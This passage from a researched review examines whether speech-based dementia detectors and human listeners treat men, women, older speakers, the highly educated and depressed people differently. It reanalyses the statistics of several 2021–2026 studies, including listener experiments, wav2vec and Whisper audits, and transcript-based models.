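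The researchers repeated the split five times and averaged the results, so the figure depends less on which women happened to be in the test set. Repeating the split doesn't add any women, though, and even with all 39, a specificity of 75 percent would have an interval from about 60 to 86 percent. The repeated splits also share many of the same people, so running a significance test as if they were five separate experiments makes a difference look more certain than it is.

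A study needs about 250 healthy people in each group to detect a difference between a specificity of 85 percent in one and 75 percent in the other. This assumes the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and 5 percent risk of finding one that doesn't exist. With 12 people per group, the chance of detecting this 10-point difference is only about one in ten. Detecting a smaller difference, between 85 and 80 percent, requires about 900 healthy people per group. Comparisons of sensitivity require similar numbers of impaired people, who are harder to recruit.

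Even the PREPARE dataset has an official test set of only 412 people. If its mix of languages and diagnoses matches that of the whole dataset, it contains about 70 Spanish speakers, of whom perhaps 40 are healthy. Dividing them by age or education would leave a handful in each category. Researchers who make many such comparisons will also find some gaps by chance. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, the probability of at least one "significant" result is about 40 percent. A small study that finds no significant gap has not shown that the tool is fair, because it may have had too few people to detect even a large gap.

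## Listening experiments: do people hear the disease more readily in men?

Perceptual bias is a tendency to hear illness more readily in one group's speech than in another's when the evidence is the same. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, report that listeners have such a bias against men. They suggest that people expect men to sound rational and steady, so they hear a man's hesitation as a symptom but may attribute a woman's to emotion or ordinary ageing. If that is right, healthy men would face more false alarms and women with AD more missed diagnoses. Software could acquire the same bias from the people who label its data or review its results.

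### Sixteen students and sixty recordings

The listeners were 16 students, eight men and eight women, with an average age of 23. All were native speakers of Mandarin and none had formally studied Greek. They heard 30 recordings in each language, half of them from people with AD. In each recording, which lasted up to a minute, a person described a picture to a health professional. The students first received background on how patients and healthy people speak. For each recording, they then chose "AD" or "healthy", marked the passages that had influenced them and wrote down their reasons. The Greek recordings always came first.

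He and colleagues measured jitter, shimmer and the share of each recording that contained speech. They then fitted a regression to estimate how the speaker's gender, the language and these three measurements change the odds of an "AD" answer. It also accounts for some listeners being more likely than others to give that answer.

Across all 960 answers, the odds of an "AD" answer were 1.41 times as high for male speakers as for female speakers (95 percent interval 1.03 to 1.94). If listeners called half of the women's recordings AD, they would call about 59 percent of comparable men's recordings AD. In Mandarin alone, the odds ratio was 2.10 (1.23 to 3.68), which would raise the men's figure to 68 percent. In Greek, it was 1.32 (0.88 to 1.99), which is not statistically significant.

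Silence affected listeners' answers much more than gender did. When the share of speech in a recording was one standard deviation higher, the odds of an "AD" answer were 78 percent lower. The software that measured this share separates speech from silence but not one speaker from another, so the health professional's words in these dialogues probably counted as speech too.

In their discussion, He and colleagues write that higher shimmer made an "AD" answer more likely, but the odds ratio in their table is 0.64, which means higher shimmer made that answer less likely. Jitter had no detectable effect.

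### Were the men simply more ill?

The regression doesn't include whether the speaker actually had AD. Listeners who perform better than chance will say "AD" more often about whichever group has more patients or sicker ones. He et al. balanced gender and age as far as the recordings allowed, but they don't report how many of the patients were men.

If slightly more of the male recordings came from patients, listeners could label men "AD" more often without being biased. Suppose that 18 of 30 male recordings and 12 of 30 female recordings come from patients, and that listeners say "AD" about 70 percent of patients and 30 percent of healthy speakers, regardless of sex. They will then say it about 54 percent of the men and 46 percent of the women, an odds ratio of 1.38. Even with equal numbers of patients, the same thing could happen if the male patients were more severely impaired, as they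 were in the data Gulzar and colleagues used. Adjusting for the three measurements of silence and voice quality corrects for some of this, since sicker people tend to pause more, but those measurements can't capture everything a listener hears.

One result from He and colleagues does favour bias. They plotted the share of listeners who said "AD" for each recording. Some healthy men had high scores, while women's scores separated patients from healthy speakers more cleanly. A surplus of men with AD can't explain why so many listeners said "AD" for some healthy men.

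But the Greek recordings can't have included many healthy men. They come from a collection of 28 controls, 71 percent of them women, and 26 patients, 73 percent of them women, according to *The structure of spontaneous speech changes in Alzheimer's disease* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). That leaves eight healthy men and seven male patients. The patients were also about six years older than the controls, on average, and had two and a half years less schooling. The collection belongs to the ADReSS-M challenge, whose organisers matched patients and controls for age and sex only in the English training data (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2024, *An Overview of the ADReSS-M Signal Processing Grand Challenge*).

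According to *Exploiting Pre-Trained ASR Models for Alzheimer's Disease Recognition Through Spontaneous Speech* (2021), the Mandarin collection contains 79 recordings from 26 people with AD, and 47 of the recordings come from one woman. A random draw of 15 patient recordings would include about nine of hers. He and colleagues didn't choose recordings at random, but they don't state that each one comes from a different person. If several are hers, the Mandarin result for women depends heavily on how she sounds.

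### 960 answers about 60 recordings

The regression accounts for differences between listeners but not between recordings. Sixteen people who hear the same man will tend to give the same answer for reasons unrelated to his sex, such as a hoarse voice or halting speech, but the regression treats their answers as 16 independent pieces of evidence about men.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *m* people judge each recording and their answers about it have a correlation of *r* beyond what the regression explains, the variance of an estimate for something fixed within a recording, such as the speaker's gender, grows by a factor of about

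1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

With 16 listeners and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4, so the margin of error doubles. The interval around the overall odds ratio of 1.41 would run from about 0.75 to 2.7, and the interval for Mandarin from 0.7 to 6.3. Both intervals would be compatible with no effect of gender or with an effect in the opposite direction. A correlation of only about 0.01 would make the overall result non-significant, and one of about 0.06 would do the same for Mandarin. Adding a term for each recording would have accounted for this correlation.

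He and colleagues also conclude that the bias was stronger in Mandarin, perhaps because the listeners knew the language, but their figures don't establish this. The Mandarin odds ratio is about 1.6 times the Greek one, but the interval around that comparison runs from roughly 0.8 to 3.2, even before allowing for differences between recordings. The two sets of recordings also differed in more than language. The Mandarin speakers described the Cookie Theft scene and the Greek speakers a lion with its cub, and the listeners had already practised on 30 recordings when they reached the Mandarin ones.

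### Separating bias from skill

Signal detection analysis, which psychologists developed for yes-or-no judgements like these, requires the listeners' sensitivity (the hit rate, *H*) and false positive rate (the false alarm rate, *F*) for each group of speakers.

The theory assumes that each recording gives the listener an impression of how ill the speaker sounds. Impressions of healthy speakers and of patients follow two overlapping bell curves, and the listener says "AD" whenever the impression exceeds some private cut-off. The distance between the two curves, written *d*′, measures skill. The position of the cut-off, written *c*, measures readiness to say "AD". If *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1, then

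*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A listener with a lower *c* needs less evidence to judge that a speaker has the disease. Bias against men would lower *c* for male speakers but leave *d*′ unchanged, whereas difficulty hearing the disease in men would lower *d*′. In a program, these would correspond to a misplaced threshold and weaker separation.

A study of family doctors shows why the distinction is useful. For *Clinical judgment of GPs for the diagnosis of dementia*, Creavin, Haworth and colleagues (2021) asked doctors at 21 practices around Bristol for their "gut feeling" about 240 patients over 70 with cognitive symptoms. A specialist who didn't know the doctors' answers then examined every patient. The table compares the doctors' results with an invented case of pure bias.

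| | Patients called ill | Healthy or milder cases called ill | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bias: women | 60% | 11% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Invented bias: men | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Bristol doctors: women | 63% | 6% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Bristol doctors: men | 50% | 15% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The doctors were worse at telling who had dementia among men than among women. Their false alarm rate was more than twice as high for men, and they also missed more of the men who had dementia. Their cut-off was nearly the same for both sexes, so the extra false alarms don't suggest a greater readiness to see dementia in men. The difference in accuracy rests on few people (nine false alarms among men and three among women), and Creavin and colleagues call the evidence for it weak. The doctors had also met these patients in person, so the study concerns whole consultations and not speech alone.

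He and colleagues could run the same analysis, because they know each speaker's diagnosis. They would need to add the diagnosis, its interaction with gender and a term for each recording to their regression. The coefficient for gender would then measure a shift in the listeners' cut-off, and the interaction would measure a difference in their skill. Even a clear shift in the cut-off would not prove bias, because healthy older men might pause more or speak more roughly than healthy older women, and listeners might be responding to those sounds rather than to the speaker's sex. Playing listeners male-sounding and female-sounding versions of the same recording would test for bias more directly.

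### A second analysis with a different answer

*Disentangling Acoustic Cues in Alzheimer's Pathology and Perception* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes from the same laboratory. The number and average age of the students, the number of recordings and the order of the languages all match the first paper, so this is almost certainly a new analysis of the same answers. It can show whether the first result holds under other statistical choices, but it isn't a replication.

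This time the researchers extracted 21 acoustic features. Their regression included pause length, variation in pitch, shimmer and the second formant (a resonance of the vocal tract), along with the speaker's age and education. Gender no longer had a significant effect. The odds ratio for men compared with women shrank from 1.41 to 1.16, with an interval from about 0.85 to 1.6. The first analysis may have attributed to gender what listeners were hearing in the pauses and pitch. But the new interval still includes the old estimate, so the second analysis neither confirms a bias nor rules one out.

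Language had made no difference in the first analysis, but in this one the odds of an "AD" answer were 2.3 times as high for Greek speech as for Mandarin. This might be because the students couldn't understand the Greek speakers and had to go by sound alone. But an effect that appears only after the control variables change is somewhat suspect, particularly when the regression again had no term for each recording. There is also no obvious reason why speakers with more education were more likely to receive an "AD" answer, since the listeners didn't know anyone's education. With so few speakers, a handful of unusual ones can produce such a pattern.

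He and colleagues then tested whether listeners use different cues for male and female speakers. Pauses that were one standard deviation longer multiplied the odds of an "AD" answer by about nine for men and four for women. More pitch variation roughly doubled the odds for women but had no clear effect for men. A higher second formant doubled the odds for men and halved them for women. The researchers conclude that people use different strategies when listening to men and women.

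That may be true, but the measurements also differ by sex. Women's shorter vocal tracts give them higher formants, for example, and the software searched for pitch between 75 and 300 hertz in men and between 100 and 500 in women. When the regression included these interactions, the gap between men and women with average values on every cue reappeared (odds ratio about 1.5, p = 0.050). Whether this experiment shows a gender bias therefore depends on the choice of regression.

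In both analyses, listeners took silence as a sign of AD. Shimmer again made an "AD" answer less likely, so the first paper's table was right and its discussion was wrong. He and colleagues suggest that a rough voice sounds tired or emotional to untrained listeners, not demented. The pitch result surprised them because researchers usually associate AD with a monotonous voice. They think the students may have treated any unusual melody as a symptom.

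### Comparing the cues that models and listeners use

In the 2026 paper, He and colleagues also examined whether software relies on the same cues as people. They trained two kinds of model on the acoustic features, one to predict whether the speaker had AD and the other to predict the share of listeners who would say so. They trained both kinds on all the recordings and then separately on each language and each sex.

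The researchers used a method called SHAP to see which features mattered in each model. For each recording, SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and its average output among the features, giving each a positive or negative share. The researchers ranked the features by the average size of their shares across all recordings. They then measured how closely the diagnostic model's ranking matched that of the model of the listeners, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

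| Recordings | AUC for diagnosis | Correlation with listeners' scores | Match between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Mandarin | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Greek | 0.60 (not significant) | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Women | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Men | 0.52 (not significant) | 0.73 | 0.06 |

For women, the diagnostic model and the model of the listeners both relied mainly on pauses. The diagnostic model for men relied mostly on shimmer, but it was no better than guessing. He and colleagues therefore rightly warn against concluding that software and people use the same evidence for women but different evidence for men. SHAP explains what a model does, whether or not the model is correct. If someone shuffled the diagnoses at random and retrained the model, SHAP would still rank the features. The male model's reliance on shimmer may reflect only accidents in a few recordings.

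The rankings would be hard to compare even if every model worked. They cover only about 20 features, and several measure nearly the same thing, such as the number of pauses and their total length. A model can use either one with nearly the same accuracy, but which one it uses changes where both rank. With so few features, the difference between a match of 0.52 and one of 0.06 could be due to chance.

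The accuracy figures are also uncertain. In every row the AUC equals the accuracy to two decimal places, which suggests that the researchers calculated it from yes-or-no answers instead of graded scores. An accuracy of 0.83 on 30 Mandarin recordings means 25 correct answers, and 0.60 on 30 Greek recordings means 18. If the sexes were about equally represented, the gap between the models for women and men is about eight recordings.

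The woman with 47 recordings could also have affected these results. He and colleagues tested each model on recordings it hadn't trained on, but they don't mention keeping all of one person's recordings in the same set. If hers were split between training and testing, a model could have recognised her voice instead of the disease. She belongs to both groups for which the diagnostic models worked, Mandarin speakers and women.

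He and colleagues present this comparison as an audit that exposes failures in particular groups, but the AUCs had already exposed the failure for men. Comparing explanations becomes useful once the AUCs have been checked, when a model works in two groups and an auditor wants to know whether it works for the same reason in both. For example, the comparison might show that an accurate model relies on pauses in women's recordings and on background noise in men's. Because each model here was trained on only one sex, the results also don't show how a single model trained on everyone would classify men.

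### Other listeners, including clinicians

Studies of other listeners show no consistent pattern by gender. In *Dementia Through Different Eyes*, Peled-Cohen, Zadok and colleagues (2025) had 27 young adults without clinical training read 514 transcripts of Cookie Theft descriptions, with ten readers judging each transcript. The majority of readers correctly identified 57 percent of the people with a diagnosis. About 65 percent of the errors were missed cases, which implies that the readers also wrongly judged a little over a quarter of the healthy speakers to have dementia. Agreement between readers was weak (a kappa of 0.28, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They tended to take short sentences as a sign of health, although these were more common among people with dementia.

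The readers didn't hear the speakers and weren't told their age or sex, and the researchers didn't compare results for men and women. A comparison would be useful because people who judged men and women differently from recordings, but not from transcripts, would probably be reacting to the voice.

Clinicians agree much better when they rate defined traits. In *Correlating natural language processing and automated speech analysis with clinician assessment* (Yeung, Iaboni and colleagues, 2021), five clinicians rated 30 Cookie Theft recordings, half of them from women, without knowing the diagnoses. Their agreement was 0.92 for word-finding difficulty and 0.91 for incoherence, where 1 is perfect agreement. They rated word-finding difficulty higher in recordings with more silent pauses and slower speech. High agreement doesn't rule out bias, because five people with similar training could all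 be stricter with men, and Yeung and colleagues didn't test for this.

The closest comparison of experts and software concerns Parkinson's disease, which affects the voice more directly than AD does. Plantinga, Sattari and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection*, tested seven neurologists and speech therapists and a model built on Whisper on the same 64 recordings. They balanced the recordings by sex, language and diagnosis and checked that the men and women were similar in age and severity, a check that He and colleagues' first analysis lacks. Both the experts and the model were more accurate for men, though the model did better than the experts on women. The experts also found second-language speakers harder to judge, because they couldn't tell whether an odd rhythm or a search for words came from the disease or from speaking a second language.

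The Parkinson's experts judged men more accurately, the Bristol doctors may have judged women more accurately, and the students may have been more willing to call men ill. The studies differ in disease, task and measure, and none has a large sample.

### Does the listeners' bias reach the software?

None of these studies tests whether listeners' biases carry over into diagnostic tools. He and colleagues (2025) raise the reasonable concern that speech-based detection may reinforce such biases, but their experiment does not test this. The biases could plausibly affect speech-based diagnosis through the labels in the training data, the choice of features or the person who reviews the result.

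The 2026 models predicted the students' verdicts about equally well for men and women, so software that uses listeners' opinions as training labels can learn to imitate them. Diagnostic tools, however, are trained on clinical diagnoses, which rest on much more than a minute of speech. Yeung and colleagues report that the diagnoses in the Pitt corpus followed neuropsychological, medical, neurological and psychiatric examinations. The first diagnosis agreed with later findings in the brain 86 percent of the time, and follow-up raised this to 91 percent. A doctor's impression of a patient's speech may still tip a borderline case, and Peled-Cohen and colleagues note that clinicians commonly use the Cookie Theft task to form a general impression. But the students' judgments are weak evidence about how clinical diagnoses go wrong.

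Finding the same gap in people and in software wouldn't prove that one caused the other. Plantinga and colleagues trained their model on diagnoses, not on the experts' verdicts about the recordings, yet the model, like the experts, was less accurate for women. Perhaps Parkinson's disease is harder to hear in women's voices. Researchers could test directly whether the labels cause the gap by training the same model twice on the same recordings, once with clinicians' diagnoses and once with labels from biomarkers, and checking both versions against the biomarkers. If the version trained on diagnoses had the larger gender gap, the labels would be the likely cause.

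A developer who, with good intentions, kept only the features that sound right to listeners would build the listeners' mistakes into the diagnostic tool. He and colleagues (2026) argue that clinicians will trust a model only if it relies on cues that people can hear. But listeners in their study treated a rough voice as a sign of health, while the diagnostic model used vocal irregularities as evidence of disease.

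Human review could introduce bias even if the software had none. Going by gut feeling, the Bristol doctors missed half of the men with dementia and 37 percent of the women. If a clinic let doctors with the same habits dismiss a positive result because the patient seemed fine, they could wrongly dismiss more men than women, although the software had detected dementia equally well in both.

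## Accuracy by gender, age, education and depression in research recordings

Researchers check whether a diagnostic model is equally accurate across groups by running it on recordings of people with known diagnoses and counting the errors in each group. In one of two detailed audits from 2026, Gulzar and colleagues reported that their model wrongly flagged healthy women more often than healthy men. In the other, Haghbin and colleagues found almost no difference between the sexes but much lower accuracy for the oldest speakers.

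### Women and men in the Pitt recordings

Gulzar and colleagues analyzed recordings of 229 speakers from the Pitt corpus, 139 patients and 90 healthy controls. They removed the interviewer's speech, reduced background noise and converted each recording into embeddings with wav2vec 2.0, a network in which each layer produces its own embeddings. The main audit used the ninth layer's embeddings and a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary that best separates two classes.

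The researchers repeated the audit on three versions of the data. The first included all 229 speakers. The second included all 90 controls and 90 randomly chosen patients. The third included 39 people in each combination of sex and diagnosis, or 156 in all.

| Data | Healthy men cleared | Healthy women cleared | Male patients found | Female patients found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 229 speakers | 86% | 68% | 76% | 83% |
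| 90 patients, 90 controls | 85% | 72% | 69% | 80% |
| 39 of each sex in both groups | 86% | 73% | 74% | 74% |

With all speakers included, the model wrongly flagged 32 percent of healthy women and 14 percent of healthy men. With equal numbers of men and women, specificity was still 13 points lower for women, and the AUC was 0.769 for women and 0.824 for men.

Balancing the data removed one likely cause of the gap. In the full data, 66 percent of the women were patients, compared with 52 percent of the men, so a model could gain accuracy by classifying women as impaired more often. It would then detect more of the female patients but also misclassify more of the healthy women, as in the first two rows of the table. In the balanced data, half of each sex were patients, so the speaker's sex no longer helped to predict the diagnosis. The difference in sensitivity disappeared, but most of the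 difference in specificity remained. Gulzar and colleagues conclude that the embeddings themselves represent women's speech less well.

Although the groups had equal numbers of men and women, the male patients were more severely impaired. This could explain the lower AUC for women but not, at least directly, the false alarms, because specificity depends only on healthy people's scores. Age doesn't explain the false alarms either. Slightly more of the healthy women were over 65 (18 of 39, compared with 14 of 39 men), but in this version the model correctly classified older and younger healthy people about equally often. The researchers don't report education, which could matter if the healthy women had less schooling than the healthy men.

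The results from Gulzar and colleagues' second model are harder to reconcile with a general problem in the embeddings. This model used the tenth layer and a small neural network, and was about as accurate overall as the first. It correctly classified 75 percent of healthy men and 78 percent of healthy women in the full data, and 78 percent of both when patients and controls were equal in number. In the gender-balanced data, it correctly classified 82 percent of healthy men and 70 percent of healthy women. Gulzar and colleagues describe the two models' patterns as similar, particularly for women, but the second model favoured men in only one of these three results.

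Chance could account for much of this. Each test included about a dozen healthy women, so a gap of 13 points amounts to one or two people. Even a single test of all 39 healthy women and 39 healthy men would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 points. The difference of 0.055 between the two AUCs has a margin of roughly 0.14. The researchers call the specificity gap statistically significant, but they treat the five overlapping splits as separate experiments when testing for significance.

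### Conflicting results on gender

Haghbin and colleagues tested SpeechCARE-AGF and a Whisper-based model on the PREPARE recordings. SpeechCARE-AGF had a true positive rate of 57.2 percent for men and 57.7 percent for women. The Whisper-based model's rates were 60.4 percent for men and 60.2 percent for women.

The researchers calculated the "true positive rate" for each group of speakers by averaging the share of healthy people whom the model called healthy, the share of people with MCI whom it called MCI, and the share of people with AD whom it called AD. One third of the rate therefore concerns people with no disease, so it does not measure sensitivity to disease. Random guessing would score 33 percent.

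An average like this can hide differences that run in opposite directions. In Gulzar and colleagues' sample of 90 patients and 90 controls, the model correctly identified 85 percent of healthy men and 69 percent of male patients, an average of 77 percent. For women, the rates were 72 and 80 percent, an average of 76 percent. The averages differ by only one point, although the model did 13 points better on healthy men than on healthy women and 11 points worse on male patients than on female patients. The near-identical rates on PREPARE could hide similar differences. Haghbin and colleagues also report slightly higher false positive rates for men, but they average those over the three classes too.

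*Assessing Bias in Machine Learning Models for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Sanz Lozano, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, found the opposite pattern in two models trained on transcripts without audio. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used hand-crafted linguistic features. The other was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. On the Pitt transcripts, sensitivity was lower for men than for women, by 11 points with the random forest and 20 points with RoBERTa. On ADReSS, the gaps were 4 and 12 points, but its test set has only 24 patients, so they amount to one or two people.

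The thesis treats the models' other errors on Pitt as nearly equal for men and women, because a measure called the average odds difference is close to zero. Writing TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, this measure is

½ [(TPR<sub>men</sub> − TPR<sub>women</sub>) + (FPR<sub>men</sub> − FPR<sub>women</sub>)].

For RoBERTa, the differences in true and false positive rates between men and women averaged −0.016, and the difference in true positive rates was −0.203. The difference in false positive rates is therefore 2 × (−0.016) + 0.203, or about 0.17. Compared with women, RoBERTa missed a larger share of the men who had AD and wrongly flagged about 17 percentage points more of the healthy men. For the random forest, the same calculation gives a false positive gap of 10 points. The transcript models gave more false alarms among men in the same corpus where Gulzar and colleagues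 found more among women.

| Study | Recordings | Input | Result by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulzar and colleagues, ninth layer | Pitt | Sound | More false alarms among women |
| Gulzar and colleagues, tenth layer | Pitt | Sound | More false alarms among women in one of three versions |
| Sanz Lozano | Pitt | Words | More missed patients and more false alarms among men |
| Sanz Lozano | ADReSS | Words | Slightly more missed patients among men |
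| He and colleagues | Mandarin and Greek | Sound | Model trained on men no better than chance |
| Haghbin and colleagues | PREPARE | Sound and words | Almost no gap in the average rate |

A speaker's sex may well affect the sound of speech and the choice of words differently. Sanz Lozano's random forest used several features, including Honoré's statistic, a measure of vocabulary that rises with the number of words a speaker uses only once. In the ADReSS transcripts men scored higher on it than women, and the model treated low scores as a sign of AD. The model could therefore classify a man with early AD as healthy because his vocabulary was still varied compared with that of the whole group. But this effect should also make false positives less common among healthy men, and the Pitt results don't fit that.

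*Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reports almost 100 percent accuracy on the Pitt corpus from the silent parts of the recordings alone. If a model can detect the diagnosis from background noise, a gap in accuracy between men and women may depend partly on how and when they were recorded. Gender can also be linked to diagnosis in the data, a problem that *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (2025) addresses for models that use transcripts.

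None of these studies shows that speech tools in general are worse for women or for men. The most informative next step would be to test a model that uses sound and one that uses transcripts on the same people, with men and women matched for severity, age and education, and to report sensitivity and specificity separately for each sex. PREPARE could support part of this comparison. Its 1,140 healthy participants include perhaps 680 women and 460 men, enough to detect a 10-point gap in specificity if each person is tested once through cross-validation. Researchers would have to account for the recordings coming from ten collections, since a difference in tasks or microphones could be mistaken for a difference between the sexes.

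### Older speakers, and models that recognise age

Gulzar and colleagues divided their speakers at age 65. In the gender-balanced data, the AUC was 0.746 for the younger group and 0.831 for the older one, and they conclude that the embeddings capture impairment less well in younger people. They also write in their abstract that younger people are more likely to be misclassified, but their error rates don't support that. In the gender-balanced data, the model correctly classified 79 percent of younger healthy people and 80 percent of older ones, and 74 percent of the patients in each age group. In the full data, it correctly classified 80 percent of younger healthy people but only 71 percent of older ones. With 90 patients and 90 controls, those figures were 84 and 69 percent.

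False alarms among older people are to be expected from these data. In the full set, 74 percent of the speakers over 65 were patients, compared with 39 percent of the younger ones, so an old-sounding voice was a good clue to the diagnosis. The corpus has too few younger patients to balance the groups by age. Balancing them by sex weakened the link between age and diagnosis, but 62 percent of the older speakers and 36 percent of the younger ones were still patients.

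A rule that ignored the recordings and called everyone over 65 impaired would have a sensitivity of 75 percent and a specificity of 60 percent in the full data, an average of 67 percent. Gulzar and colleagues achieved 63 percent with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a standard set of measurements of how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies. The wav2vec 2.0 models reached about 80 percent, so they must have learned something beyond this rule, but some of their accuracy may still come from age.

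*Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* (Shukla, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues, 2026) compared a large neural network trained on speech with a simple regression that used only each person's exact age and sex. The data came from 73 people with dementia and 148 controls in the Bridge2AI Voice Dataset who completed suitable tasks. The speech model had an AUC of 0.895, and the regression had an AUC of 0.905. Among people aged 60 to 80, the speech model's AUC fell to 0.809 and the regression's to 0.598.

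The speech model's lead in that narrower age range may come from another flaw in the dataset. Seventy of the 73 people with dementia came from Canada, and none of the controls did, so the network may have learned to recognise the recording site rather than signs of dementia. Shukla and colleagues therefore do not treat the 0.809 as an estimate of how well speech reveals dementia. They recommend that every study of this kind report how well age and sex alone would classify the same people.

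The problem for older people was different on PREPARE, where both of Haghbin and colleagues' models had an average rate of about 46 percent for the oldest group, compared with 77 to 83 percent for younger people. This is the largest gap in either audit. Again, the average doesn't show what kind of error the models made. The two invented models below have the same score. The last column assumes equal numbers of people with MCI and AD.

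| Invented model | Healthy people called healthy | People with MCI called MCI, AD or healthy | People with AD called AD, MCI or healthy | Average rate | Impaired people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confuses MCI with AD | 63% | 12%, 80%, 8% | 63%, 29%, 8% | 46% | 92% |
| Takes impaired people for healthy | 63% | 12%, 8%, 80% | 63%, 7%, 30% | 46% | 45% |

A clinic that refers everyone with a result of MCI or AD to a specialist could use the model that confuses the two and still refer nearly all the patients. With the other model, it would miss more than half of them.

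The figures in the table are close to the real ones. Among the oldest speakers, SpeechCARE-AGF correctly labelled only 12.2 percent of the people with MCI, and the Whisper model 14.4 percent. The overall rate was 46 percent, so the average for healthy people and people with AD must have been about 63 percent. The overall rate would have been that high if the models had recognised MCI equally often. The MCI group seems to have been very small, because the percentages fit 18 people tested in five training runs, with two or three of them correctly labelled in a typical run.

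Haghbin and colleagues link the low rate to mHuBERT, the audio network in SpeechCARE-AGF. They think its training on unlabelled sound makes it sensitive to the slower and more irregular speech of old age. But the Whisper model doesn't use mHuBERT, and its rate for the oldest group was the same. The cause may be training data more broadly. *Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers train most audio networks on the general population, while voices change substantially after 60. Healthy people in their late eighties may also sound more like people with MCI, in which case a better network would help only a little.

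The two audits' results on age conflict less than they appear to. Gulzar and colleagues put everyone over 65 in one group, while Haghbin and colleagues found the problem mainly in people over 80, who make up about a third of PREPARE. The direction of the age gap also varies in Sanz Lozano's results. On ADReSS, the random forest was 22 percentage points more likely to flag people under 65 than older people, whether or not they had AD. On Pitt, its error rates for the two age groups differed by about three points.

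For RoBERTa on Pitt, Sanz Lozano reports "substantial underdiagnosis" of younger people, because the model flagged them only 60 percent as often as older people. That ratio, known as disparate impact, does not adjust for how many people in each group have AD. A smaller share of the younger speakers in Pitt have AD, so even a perfect model would flag them less often. RoBERTa's sensitivity was about eight points lower for the younger group, a much smaller difference than the ratio suggests.

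### Education

People with graduate degrees had some of the lowest detection rates in Haghbin and colleagues' audit, 45.8 percent for SpeechCARE-AGF and 43.8 percent for the Whisper model. Their false positive rates were also higher. Vocabulary could explain the missed cases. Someone who starts with a large vocabulary can lose part of it and still sound better than average, so a model might classify that person as healthy despite their MCI. Concern about education usually centres on the opposite problem, that healthy people with little schooling do badly on tests.

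The audit can't show whether this happened. The average rate combines missed patients with false alarms, and Haghbin and colleagues think the small number of graduates may explain the result. The researchers also used a statistical model to predict education from age, gender and language for the 35 percent of participants whose education was missing. The model would normally assign the same education level to two 78-year-old Spanish-speaking women with no recorded education, even if one had left school at 12 and the other was a retired professor.

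For over a third of the participants, the education label is a statistical model's guess based on age, sex and language. If the guesses are mostly unrelated to people's actual schooling, they make a real accuracy gap between education levels look smaller. They can also create a gap where none exists. For example, if the model assigned many people over 80 to one education level, accuracy for that level would be lower because accuracy is low in the oldest group. Repeating the comparison with only the 65 percent whose education is on record would be a simple check, though it would leave even fewer graduates.

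### Depression

Gulzar and colleagues found that their main model was less likely to mistake cognitively healthy people for people with dementia if they had depression. One would expect the opposite, since depression can slow speech and lengthen pauses. The model correctly identified 95 to 100 percent of healthy people with depression, depending on the version of the data, but only 73 to 76 percent of those without it. In the gender-balanced data, the AUC was 0.950 for depressed speakers and 0.768 for the others.

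Only ten of the healthy controls were depressed, so a typical test included about three of them. Seven of the ten were men, whom this model correctly classified as healthy more often than women. If depression made no difference, and the model had an 86 percent chance of classifying each man correctly and a 73 percent chance for each woman, it would still classify all ten correctly about one time in seven. Gulzar and colleagues acknowledge that the small number probably explains the result. With their second model, the figure for the gender-balanced data fell from 100 to 88 percent, a change that one or two people could produce.

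The patients provide somewhat more data, since 51 of the 139 were depressed. In the full data, the model identified 81 percent of patients both with and without depression. In the gender-balanced data, it identified 70 percent of those with depression and 77 percent of those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The depression was mostly mild, however. Anyone who scored 8 or more on the Hamilton scale counted as depressed, and the depressed patients averaged 11.2.

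Gulzar and colleagues also tested whether models trained to detect impairment could identify depressed speakers, and whether models trained to detect depression could identify impaired speakers. Both results were close to guessing. This is mild evidence that the impairment models weren't simply detecting low mood. But even models trained to find depression among the patients averaged at most 61 percent for sensitivity and specificity, so the recordings may contain too little information about depression for this test to reveal any overlap with impairment.

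The most important group to test is patients who come to a memory clinic because of forgetfulness and turn out to have depression without dementia. Ten cognitively healthy research volunteers can't represent them. A useful study would recruit these patients, follow them long enough to be sure of the diagnosis and report how many the software wrongly flagged.

### Language models, dialect and race

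Large language models are now used as detectors, but research on them has concentrated on overall accuracy. Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, tested models that take in both sound and text. Without further training, Qwen2.5-Omni was no better than guessing on the ADReSS recordings. Training it to give written reasons for its diagnoses and adding a small classifier that used its internal representations raised the AUC to 0.936. Huang and colleagues combined embeddings from two language models of the same family and reached 92.4 percent accuracy on 119 test speakers from the ADReSS challenges.

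High accuracy on a small test set makes differences between groups harder to detect. The model was 92.4 percent accurate and made nine errors. That averages about two each for male patients, female patients, male controls and female controls, too few to reveal anything but a very large gap.

An auditor also cannot rely on the reasons a language model gives, because Wang and colleagues found that these were sometimes invented or inconsistent. A model could attribute its answer to long pauses and vague words when the speaker's age or accent had been the deciding factor. Counting errors by group is more dependable. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) reports such counts for three fine-tuned language models and other detectors, tested on healthy people in Britain who speak English as an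 additional language.

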